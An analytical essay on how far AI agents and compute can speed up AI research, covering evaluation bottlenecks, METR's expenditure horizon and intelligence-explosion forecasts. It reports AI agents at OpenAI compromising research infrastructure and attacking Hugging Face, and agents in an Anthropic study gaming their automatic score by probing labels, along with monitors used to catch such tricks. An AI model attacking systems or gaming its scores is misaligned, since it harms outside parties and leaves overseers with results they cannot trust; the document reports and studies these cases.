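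Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. With 129 moments, the margin of error on the 64% figure is about 8 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain Mythos Preview's lead over the researchers.

Anthropic picked moments where the human decision had room for improvement, which favoured the models. It then ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This second selection favoured the researchers, but it also showed that the judge didn't simply prefer whatever an AI had written.

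Neither figure shows how often a model would choose better in ordinary research. That depends on how common weak decisions are:

overall success = 0.64 × *q* + 0.20 × (1 − *q*)

Here *q* is the share of decisions that resemble the weak moments, and the rest resemble the strong ones. If the 20% also applies to Mythos Preview, *q* would have to be above 68% for the model to beat people more than half the time. Anthropic doesn't report *q*, and most real decisions probably lie somewhere between the two sets.

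A laboratory could have such a model suggest each next step and let the researcher take the suggestion when it looked better than their own plan. This would avoid some detours, provided that researchers could recognise a good suggestion without knowing how the session would end, which the judge did know. Reading each suggestion would also take some of their time.

The test covers short-term decisions within a session, and a model that is good at them may still be poor at choosing what a team should study for the next year. Those choices are harder to test because they take much longer to prove right or wrong.

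### Safety restrictions at OpenAI

Safety checks can hold up research even when people have plenty of time to review and decide. The restrictions OpenAI imposed in the summer of 2026 show how a laboratory uses its compute when it can't run the experiments it wants.

On July 20, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service used for training and later restored it with significant additional restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported that the pause was a response to an autonomous cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work to the new environment.

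On August 7, after early evidence that the Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, a second restriction limited researchers to running it in higher-security environments. In the following week, the number of processors allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

These percentages make it possible to estimate the allocation, which OpenAI doesn't give in absolute numbers. If the total before August 7 was 100 units, it changed roughly as follows:

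| Models | Before August 7 | Following week |
|---|---:|---:|
| Astra class | 25 | 10 |
| Other classes | 75 | 87 |
| Total | 100 | 98 |

Almost all the processors therefore stayed in use for reinforcement learning. OpenAI says the figures are consistent with researchers moving some of their work to other models, and some of its researchers reported doing so. Adding ordinary processors would not have let them run more experiments on Astra, because they were limited by access to secure environments.

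The small change in the total doesn't mean that OpenAI lost only 2% of its progress that week. Researchers would normally put compute where they expect it to be most useful, so the work they switched to was probably worth less to them than the work they had to stop. The loss depends on how much less:

| Assumption | Fall in the value of the week's research |
|---|---:|
| An hour of compute is equally valuable on any model | 2% |
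| An hour on Astra is worth twice as much as an hour on another model | 14% |
| Hours were equally valuable before, but the extra ones on other models produced nothing | 15% |

These are illustrations, since OpenAI published no measure of what the experiments achieved. The true loss could be larger if the next main model depended on results that only Astra could provide, or smaller if researchers merely postponed their Astra experiments and learned something useful in the meantime.

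The figures cover only one week and only the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analysed. They leave out the larger disruption after July 20, when total compute for this training did fall, and the time staff spent rebuilding their workflows. Some of the work during the restrictions was also valuable. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the compute for Astra-class experiments went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements, which OpenAI needed before it could safely continue.

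## Experiments where AI systems research against a fixed score

People can remove much of the evaluation bottleneck by choosing a goal and an automatic score in advance. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, they did this and then left AI agents to try as many ideas as the budget allowed. Judging another attempt required only compute, so these experiments come close to showing what compute achieves when evaluation doesn't limit research.

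### Speeding up training code

Anthropic gives each model it releases the same task. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

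A 52-fold speed-up is 5.7 doublings, while a fourfold one is 2. If every later doubling took as long as each of the first two, a person would need 11 to 23 hours to match Mythos Preview. The true figure is probably higher, because programmers usually find the easiest speed-ups first. Anthropic compares models rather than compute budgets, so the result is better evidence about improved AI than about extra compute.

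Laboratories want faster code, so this score has few problems of validity. But a gain this large requires slow starting code, and companies have presumably tuned the code for their main models much more carefully. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) cites smaller gains in Google's production systems. Google's coding agent, AlphaEvolve, made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster. It also found a better way to schedule jobs, which recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute.

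### Supervising a strong model with a weak one

In April 2026 Anthropic published a study of a research problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The problem stands in for that of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, chose the problem, the data and the score, which they call performance gap recovered:

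*PGR* = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

The teacher is the weak model, and the student is the strong model after training with the teacher's help. The ceiling is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher got 60% of cases right and the ceiling were 80%, a student that got 70% right would score 0.5.

Both models were small, so each training run took less than two hours. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and scored 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and scored 0.97. Their compute and model calls cost about $18,000. At $150 an hour and eight hours a day, the two researchers' time would have cost about $16,800, so the agents recovered about four times as much of the gap for a similar price.

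Progress depended on more than the number of agents. When Wen and colleagues gave the nine agents no separate starting points, they all soon pursued similar ideas. The agents still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human researchers, but much less than when each agent had its own vague direction. This is an example of stepping on toes, or duplicated effort.

The gains only partly carried over to new data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics problems and 0.47 on coding problems, neither of which the agents had used to develop it. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and reduced performance on coding.

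Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it had scored 0.78, so the trial doesn't show how the method that scored 0.97 would have done. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of extracting the strong model's opinions was too simple. One failed attempt is weak evidence that such methods can't work at scale, but the 0.97 score doesn't show progress on production models either.

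The automatic score also needed human supervision. On mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents also changed single answers and watched how the score moved, which revealed the correct labels. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks and had to find and disqualify the results that relied on them. Limiting submissions suppressed the tricks only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

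### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic's next study used several scores at once. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, picked ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). They chose three to five benchmarks for each. On every benchmark they measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method closed:

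share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%. A method scored zero overall if it failed to improve on just one benchmark. This made it harder to do well by exploiting a single flawed test.

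Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and shared their results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one H200 processor. An AI monitor read the code beforehand and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. A separate check disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

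Model calls cost about $4 per agent-hour, or at most $960 per failure, which is less than the $1,200 cost of eight hours of a human researcher's time at the study's rate. Training the roughly 150 methods that the agents tried for each failure adds about 75 processor-hours.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The selected methods also reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all comparisons made using Petri, a tool that tests models in simulated conversations. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise only one benchmark, the result did not generalise. Much of the success therefore came from people choosing a varied set of tests.

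The comparison with human researchers is less informative. Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, giving each up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents had about 150 scored attempts. The best of so many noisy scores is also likely to be too high.

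The size of the agents' advantage also depends on the human baseline. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the ideas of six human researchers closed 20% on average. But according to Anthropic, Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Even giving each of the five agents a different human idea didn't help, although varied starting points did help in the weak-to-strong study. This may be because Chen and colleagues' agents began with a shared survey of the literature. Removing the survey lowered the score by nearly nine percentage points in a test on sycophancy, but Chen and colleagues ran that test only once.

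In a last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten failures in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. This task is closer to production work than the weak-to-strong trial, but the 65% comes from the same kind of Petri audit that the agent was optimising against. Anthropic's full training also serves purposes beyond correcting these ten failures. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains in any of their experiments survive the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that a production model might undergo.

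### More attempts at the same score

Automatic scores let a laboratory use more compute to run more attempts, almost without limit. *AIRA₂* (2026), from Meta, describes a system in which the number of experiments grows in proportion to the number of processors. It also reports that earlier research agents, which chose solutions by their score on validation data, overfit that data during long searches, so their real performance fell. *AIRA₂* hides part of the evaluation from the agents to prevent this.

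*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gave AI agents and human experts the same research engineering problems. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agents. The agents tested ideas more than ten times as fast but gained less from extra time. Current agents are much more capable, so the time experts needed to overtake them is out of date.

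### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR turned this crossing point into a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers would make equal progress on the same problem. The agent would make more progress than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. The budget includes the cost of experiments as well as model calls or wages.

METR measured it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 processors. Contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 2. METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors and had an AI model estimate how much work other contributions had taken. It concluded that a 1% improvement takes people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The expected human gain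 from a budget of *x* dollars is therefore:

human gain in per cent = *x* ÷ 2,500

METR then gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 each and started them from the contest's 78th record. It re-ran their solutions many times to rule out lucky results, and the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared. Opus 4.8 made a real gain of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. People would have been expected to gain 4% for $10,000.

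The expenditure horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. It depends heavily on the estimate of human costs, so METR also calculated it for other values. Dividing each horizon by the assumed human cost of a 1% improvement gives the agent's own gain at that budget:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon, Opus 4.8 | Gain at that budget | Horizon, GPT-5.5 | Gain at that budget |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
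| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

The gains rise sharply from the first row to the second but barely rise in the third, so the agents soon ran out of improvements. Between the last two rows, spending about four times as much raised the gain for Opus 4.8 from 1.32% to 1.44%, an elasticity of about 0.06. For GPT-5.5 the elasticity was about 0.02. The $14,400 figure is above METR's stated budget for a run, so it may be an extrapolation. Even so, spending beyond the first few thousand dollars added very little, although the agents could still score as many solutions as they liked.

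Experiments took 70–90% of the money in most runs. METR thinks its agents used processors inefficiently and that a better set-up would reach the same gains for less money, but it doesn't expect this to raise the maximum gain much. Compute wasn't the main constraint for people either. The two contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on processors for all their records, and one of them said ideas were the bottleneck.

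The contest still needed some human judgement. METR asked the contest's maintainer which of the agents' changes were worth adopting. He rejected three, two because they were too brittle. One of the brittle changes stopped updating part of the model when the model was about to reach the target. He estimated that only 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's would be acceptable, leaving gains of about 0.9% and 0.5%.

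These results come from one problem that people had already optimised for almost two years, with some help from AI. The human cost estimate leaves out research that contributors borrowed from elsewhere, so the true cost may be higher than $2,500 for each 1%. METR tested agents working alone, and people working with agents might do better than either would alone.

Agents can find more improvements in less heavily optimised code. Cunningham and Shetty describe an experiment in which the researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent improve the training of a small language model. Each attempt took about five minutes on one H100. The agent tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by roughly 11%. Karpathy had not found these changes himself, but he did not consider them groundbreaking.

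### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty explain such results by comparing research to picking apples. A robot is cheap and fast but can reach only the low branches, while a person is slower but can reach the whole tree. The tree doesn't grow new apples, so the robot soon has few left within reach.

Let *λ* be the share of possible improvements that an agent can find. Spending on agents is *x*ₐ and spending on people is *x*ₕ, and *r*ₐ and *r*ₕ are the rates at which each finds the remaining improvements within reach. The share of improvements still undiscovered is then:

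remaining = *λ* × *e*^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ − *r*ₐ*x*ₐ) + (1 − *λ*) × *e*^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ)

The first term covers improvements that agents can find, which shrink when anyone works on them, and the second covers improvements that only people can find.

Suppose an algorithm has 100 possible improvements and agents can find 40 of them, so *λ* is 0.4. Let *r*ₐ be 1 and *r*ₕ be 0.1, with spending measured in thousands of dollars. For the same money, agents then find the improvements within their reach ten times as fast as people do. The table shows the expected number of discoveries. In the last column, the laboratory divides its money optimally between agents and people.

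| Total spending | Agents only | People only | Best combination |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $1,000 | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| $2,000 | 35 | 18 | 35 |
| $5,000 | 40 | 39 | 52 |
| $10,000 | 40 | 63 | 71 |
| $20,000 | 40 | 86 | 89 |

The expenditure horizon in this example is about $5,100, where agents and people would each find about 40 improvements. With another $5,100, people would find another 24 and agents would find almost none. Doubling the spending on agents therefore doesn't necessarily double the amount of human work they can replace.

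The elasticity of discoveries with respect to spending on agents is *r*ₐ*x*ₐ ÷ (*e*^(*r*ₐ*x*ₐ) − 1). It starts near 1 and falls to 0.58 at $1,000 and 0.03 at $5,000. The NanoGPT elasticities were similarly low near the top of METR's budgets.

A laboratory should stop spending on agents before they have found everything they can. The best point to switch is where another dollar buys as much from people as from agents:

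*x*ₐ = (1 ÷ *r*ₐ) × ln[*λ*(*r*ₐ − *r*ₕ) ÷ ((1 − *λ*)*r*ₕ)]

In the example, this gives ln(0.36 ÷ 0.06) = ln 6 ≈ 1.8, or about $1,800. By then the agents have found a third of all possible improvements, and the laboratory should spend the rest of its money on people.

The number of improvements agents find also depends on how much work has already gone into the algorithm. If people had already spent $10,000 on it, 37 improvements would remain and agents could find at most 15 of them. If other agents had already searched it thoroughly, a new agent of the same kind would find hardly any. A more capable model would raise *λ*, say from 0.4 to 0.6, and let agents find up to 20 more improvements. Progress from agents would therefore come in jumps as new models appeared, though frequent releases could make it look smooth.

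The deliberately simple model divides improvements sharply into those an agent can find and those it can't, and assumes that experiments are never scarce. It also leaves out new opportunities that human discoveries create for agents, which Cunningham and Shetty expect in practice. For example, when someone invents a new training method, agents can tune its settings. These opportunities would replace some of the improvements agents have already found, so returns would fall more slowly than in the table.

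Cunningham and Shetty estimate that an agent's contribution to a well-studied problem is worth about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another. They call this a very loose reading of the evidence. METR's later figure of $3,300 corresponds to 22 hours.

### How much of AI research could have such a score

These experiments matter most if laboratories can score much of their work automatically. Anthropic's argument that progress is mostly incremental gives some reason to think they can. Laboratories can score a large-scale training run by its loss, a program by its running time, and many changes to a finished model by benchmarks. Anthropic also suggests that agents might make up for their lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas will work, by trying a large number of ideas.

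Researchers chose the problems in these experiments partly because they were easy to score. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a weak-to-strong problem unusually well suited to automation. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or automatic audits can measure. METR looked for a problem with a clear goal, regular progress and results that were easy to verify. Wijk and colleagues say their tasks had clearer goals and faster feedback than real research engineering.

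*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many important alignment research tasks are vague and hard to supervise, so agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Its case is theoretical and doesn't show how common such errors are. The open-ended papers that experts judged and failed are some evidence for it, although the experts did notice the problems in those papers.

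Slow feedback can limit research even when the goal is clear and the score is fixed. Five agents working in parallel can test 150 methods in 15 hours if each method takes half an hour to train. If the bad behaviour appeared only in tests that lasted three days, the same search would take 90 days. Chen and colleagues raise this problem and worry that it could make alignment progress more slowly than capabilities. METR notes that an accurate test of a change to pretraining may cost millions of dollars, although laboratories use small trials as cheaper substitutes.

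Consistent with these limits, gains carried over in some experiments but not others. AlphaEvolve's faster code was useful in production because speed was both the score and the goal. The fixes for alignment failures generalised to somewhat larger models after researchers had assembled varied benchmarks. The weak-to-strong method, developed on small models and a single type of data, produced no measurable gain in production. Automatic scores therefore seem most reliable for making software more efficient and less reliable for developing new training methods. None of these experiments tested whether agents could choose a laboratory's research priorities.

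A laboratory wouldn't need a score for most of its research to benefit from compute. Suppose the invented laboratory can score a certain share of its experiments automatically, and its staff evaluate 50 of the others each week. If agents propose enough experiments, integration keeps up and 6% of experiments remain useful, the weekly number of improvements is:

| Share with an automatic score | 100 experiments a week | 1,000 experiments a week |
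|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 3 | 3 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 9 |
| 60% | 6 | 39 |
| 100% | 6 | 60 |

Even with a 10% share, ten times the compute can raise output by a factor of 2.5, an elasticity of 0.4. The researchers' choice of unusually suitable problems therefore does not by itself show that compute is useless elsewhere in the laboratory.

The assumption that 6% of experiments remain useful is harder to defend. With a 10% share and 1,000 experiments a week, automatic scoring would supply 6 of the 9 weekly improvements. If the agents could find only 40 improvements in that part of the research, they would run out in about seven weeks at the initial rate. In practice, discoveries would slow well before then, and the total would fall towards 3 a week until the laboratory had a better model or its staff had found new problems to score.

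## Whether better AI relieves the stage that limits it

Once agents have found every improvement within their reach, a laboratory needs a better model or new problems to score. The research keeps producing better models. If they also speed up evaluation, it may no longer be the bottleneck next year.

### The feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues start from Jones's model of idea production and add AI as an input. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help researchers find better algorithms. Acceleration is self-sustaining if this loop keeps making progress faster while human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. In the version that the paper compares with data, the condition is:

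return to research × response of research effort × response of capability > 1

Each factor is an elasticity. The return to research is the long-run percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort. The next factor is the percentage rise in research effort when AI becomes 1% more capable, and the last is the percentage rise in capability when algorithms become 1% more efficient.

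Because the factors multiply, one small factor weakens the whole loop. If AI wrote code ten times as fast but nobody could evaluate the extra results, useful research effort would hardly rise and the middle factor would be close to zero.

Fully automating AI research isn't enough to guarantee the "intelligence explosion" that the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted in the 1960s. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set one off. But even if AI systems did all the research, progress could still slow down if each new idea were much harder to find than the last.

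### The calibration

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across existing models, those trained with *x* times as much compute score about 6.5 × ln *x* points higher. They assume that more efficient algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so tripling efficiency adds about 7.1 points.

They take the return to research from past growth. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1. The condition is then:

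1 × response of research effort × 6.5 > 1

Each extra ECI point has to raise research productivity by more than about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.154).

We can estimate the actual response from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to ln 4 ÷ 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken almost a twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

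For efficiency to keep tripling every year without more staff or compute, better AI would have to triple research effort. If each point raises research effort by 9%, the 7.1 points from a year's progress raise it by a factor of only 1.9. The table gives the same calculation for other values. Its last column assumes an exponent of 0.5 for duplicated effort and another of 0.5 for harder ideas.

| Productivity gain per ECI point | Product of the three factors | Rise in research effort when efficiency triples | Pace of progress after efficiency doubles, other inputs fixed |
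|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0 | none | 0.71 |
| 4.3% | 0.28 | 1.4 times | 0.78 |
| 8.7% | 0.56 | 1.9 times | 0.86 |
| 15.4% | 1 | 3 times | 1 |
| 20% | 1.3 | 4.2 times | 1.11 |

Below the threshold, AI still speeds up research, but progress slows again unless the laboratory keeps adding people or processors.

### The weakest inputs

The fourfold gain is the least reliable number. It comes from a survey, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey about Opus 4.6, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's objections included the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and people's difficulty judging their own productivity. METR's own survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per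 point.

Making people more productive also raises total research effort by less than their productivity gain, since much of that effort consists of experiments. If labour makes up a third of research costs and the elasticity of substitution is one, making staff four times as productive multiplies research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, which is 3% per point.

The calculation could also be too pessimistic, because it averages over 16 points. If AI raised productivity to 1.5 times its starting level over the first 10 points and to 4 times its starting level over the last 6, the latest gains would be worth 16% per point, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the response has been increasing, but nobody has measured it point by point.

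The threshold depends on how fast efficiency and research effort have grown. The next table shows the threshold recalculated for several estimates of efficiency growth that the paper lists, and for faster growth in research effort.

| Growth of algorithmic efficiency per year | Threshold if research effort triples each year | Threshold if it grows fivefold |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.5 times | 18% | 27% |
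| 3 times | 15% | 23% |
| 3.5 times | 13% | 20% |
| 10 times | 7% | 11% |

The highest estimate of efficiency growth lowers the threshold to 7%, below the 9% response, which would reverse the paper's conclusion. But this estimate fits badly with the slope of 6.5. If training compute also grew 4.5-fold a year, models should gain about 25 ECI points a year, and Anthropic's models took more than a year to gain 16. A lower slope would fit better and would raise the threshold again.

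Faster growth in research effort is plausible too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has grown much faster than before but efficiency growth hasn't sped up much, the return to research is lower than one.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the response without asking staff, by multiplying the share of research spending that goes to running AI agents by a number, *γ*, that compares making agents more capable with running more of them. Estimates based on older models put *γ* between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach the threshold, agents would have to take up half of all research spending if *γ* is 0.3, and slightly more than all of it if *γ* is 0.15. The method relies on cost shares, so it has the same weakness when a laboratory can't buy the inputs it needs. No company has published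 the share of its research spending that goes to running agents.

In a note published by METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose. They don't consider the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### Growth spurts

A loop above the threshold may later fall below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training more than others, which could cause "growth spurts."

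Suppose training needs two processes and AI improves only one of them. If the compute costs of the two add up, overall efficiency *A* depends on their separate efficiencies *A*₁ and *A*₂:

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

As AI improves the easy process, *A*₂, that process uses a shrinking share of the total resources. Further improvements to it then save little overall, so they make the next model only slightly better at research.

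In the following example, the easy process uses 90% of the resources at first. The exponents are again 0.5, and the loop's strength would be three times the threshold if the hard process needed no resources.

| Efficiency of the easy process | Overall efficiency | Easy process's share of the cost | Pace of overall progress |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 82% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 64% | 2.2 |
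| 10 | 5.3 | 47% | 2.0 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 23% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 8% | 0.25 |

Progress more than doubles in speed, then slows to a quarter of its original speed. Someone who measured it only during the first fivefold improvement would see a self-sustaining acceleration. The hard process, which initially used a tenth of the resources, limits the total gain to a factor of 10.

A spurt can also end because a process reaches a natural limit. If a program already uses half of a processor's theoretical capacity, making it more efficient can at most double its speed.

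### Cheap and costly verification

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as in making a finished model less expensive to run. They expect less help with new model architectures, which take a lot of resources to verify. They don't treat evaluation as a separate process, but their reasoning can be extended to it.

In the 20-day research cycle, coding and running experiments take 12 days, and evaluating and deciding take 8. Suppose each new generation of AI halves the 12 days. The table shows how much the whole cycle speeds up for three rates of improvement in the other 8 days.

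| Generations of AI | Evaluation and decisions never get faster | They get 1.2 times as fast each generation | They get twice as fast each generation |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 8 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 32 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 15 | 1,024 |

If evaluation never improves, research stops accelerating at 2.5 times its original speed. If evaluation improves slowly, research keeps getting faster, but after a few generations each new one adds only about a fifth to its speed, however much AI speeds up coding. An evaluation bottleneck therefore limits the rate of acceleration but doesn't have to stop it.

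AI has improved quickly at some kinds of evaluation. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce published results using the original researchers' code and data. According to Anthropic, success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to the benchmark's ceiling fifteen months later. A laboratory could use this ability to catch reported experimental results that aren't real, which were one of the main problems with the papers that AI agents wrote.

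Laboratories already use AI judges on a very large scale to filter training data and grade answers, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). One workshop participant had used internal AI tools to make about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made himself. But making many tests doesn't guarantee that many of them are valid, as METR's trial of AI-designed evaluations showed.

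Better AI could also make evaluation harder. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) discusses how automation could help or hinder human oversight of research, which includes checking AI-generated work for errors. Automation frees researchers' time for checking, and agents leave detailed logs that make their work easier to audit than a person's. But agents also produce more work to check, their mistakes may be harder to notice, and researchers who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors.

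Money is a slower way to relieve the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues add a loop to their model in which more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more compute and data. This loop can cause acceleration even when the research loop is too weak to do so. But in a laboratory limited by expert judgement, spending all the revenue on processors would have little effect on research. Some of it would have to pay for evaluators, new tests or experiments whose results are easier to judge.

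### Forecasts of a fast speed-up

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate what would happen after AI had fully automated AI research. They assume that 30 AI systems replace each researcher, that these systems are as capable as the researcher and think 30 times as fast, and that compute stays constant from then on.

Their simulation has three main inputs:

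| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---:|---:|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Return to software research | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Improvement possible before software reaches its limits | 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times | not stated |

Software progress keeps accelerating if the return is above one, until the limits get close. The simulation gives about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years' worth would. The chances of the same amounts of progress within four months are 40% and 10%.

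Davidson and Houlden assume that software and compute each caused half of recent AI progress. With constant compute, three years of total progress therefore requires six years' worth of software progress. A steady eightfold speed-up in software progress would deliver four years of total progress in one year, so the three-year result doesn't require any further acceleration. Getting ten years of total progress in one year requires an average speed-up of 20 times, so the speed-up would have to increase during the year unless it started far above the median.

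The estimate of the initial speed-up rests mostly on judgement. Davidson and Houlden draw partly on a survey of five AI researchers, whose direct estimates of the speed-up in total progress averaged 5 times. When they estimated each source of speed-up separately, the average was 14 times. Davidson and Houlden describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

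The forecast also assumes that humans never hold up the research by pausing to understand a result, check that a system is safe or assess legal risks. Even small pauses would matter at these speeds. The table applies Amdahl's law to the median case, assuming that the initial speed-up stays constant for a year and that humans still do the work that took up some of the original research time.

| Share of original research time that stays at human speed | Speed-up of software research | Years of AI progress in one year |
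|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 8 | 4.0 |
| 5% | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 3.3 | 1.7 |

If people still did only a tenth of the work, no faster than before, the median case would fall short of three years of progress in one year. This may not happen, because a company could drop the human checks, as the software company in He and colleagues' study did with some of its code reviews. The speed-up would then depend on whether AI evaluates as well as the people it replaces.

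Other forecasts are hard to compare because they concern different events. In August 2025, METR asked experts and experienced forecasters how likely the growth rate of effective compute was to triple by 2029. The median expert answered 20%, and the median forecaster 8%. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. His estimate could be compatible with the lower ones METR collected, since an AI system could build its successor without being much faster than people.

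Anthropic has described three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls, which the company considers unlikely. In the second, people continue to set the direction of research while AI multiplies their output. The Decoder reports that Anthropic sees itself on this path and thinks companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. In the third, AI systems design their own successors. A summary in the newsletter *The Capitalist's Conscience* describes people in this future as overseers of a virtual laboratory, where the pace of research depends more on compute than on human labour.

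Compute can set the pace only if the overseers don't become the bottleneck. If they have to approve each important result, more processors would only give them more results to approve. The third future therefore requires AI systems to do nearly all of the evaluation, or people to make only a few decisions that don't delay the rest of the work.

### Brakes on the feedback loop

In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI research becomes up to 100 times as fast. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert responded in *State of play of AI progress*, published in Interconnects in 2025, arguing that this kind of acceleration is very unlikely within a few years.

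His main objection is that AI research is messy. Researchers look through data, build up intuitions and start large training runs on a hunch. He argues that AI systems are becoming good at rapid trial and error on narrow signals, such as a loss or a benchmark score. This produces useful gains, but he doesn't think it leads to ideas such as training GPT-3.

Lambert also thinks data slows progress. While working on Tülu 3, a family of open models, his team found that a small set of synthetic instruction-following examples also improved mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that a search could not have reached through gradual improvement. However, a search that scored every candidate dataset on many benchmarks could have detected the same effect, so the example is better evidence for broad evaluation than against automation.

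He considered compute scarce, so he doubted that companies would let automated researchers freely use billions of dollars of it. Later events have weakened this objection more than his others, since OpenAI has quickly moved research compute to coding agents. But people still direct the work that uses this compute, as he expected.

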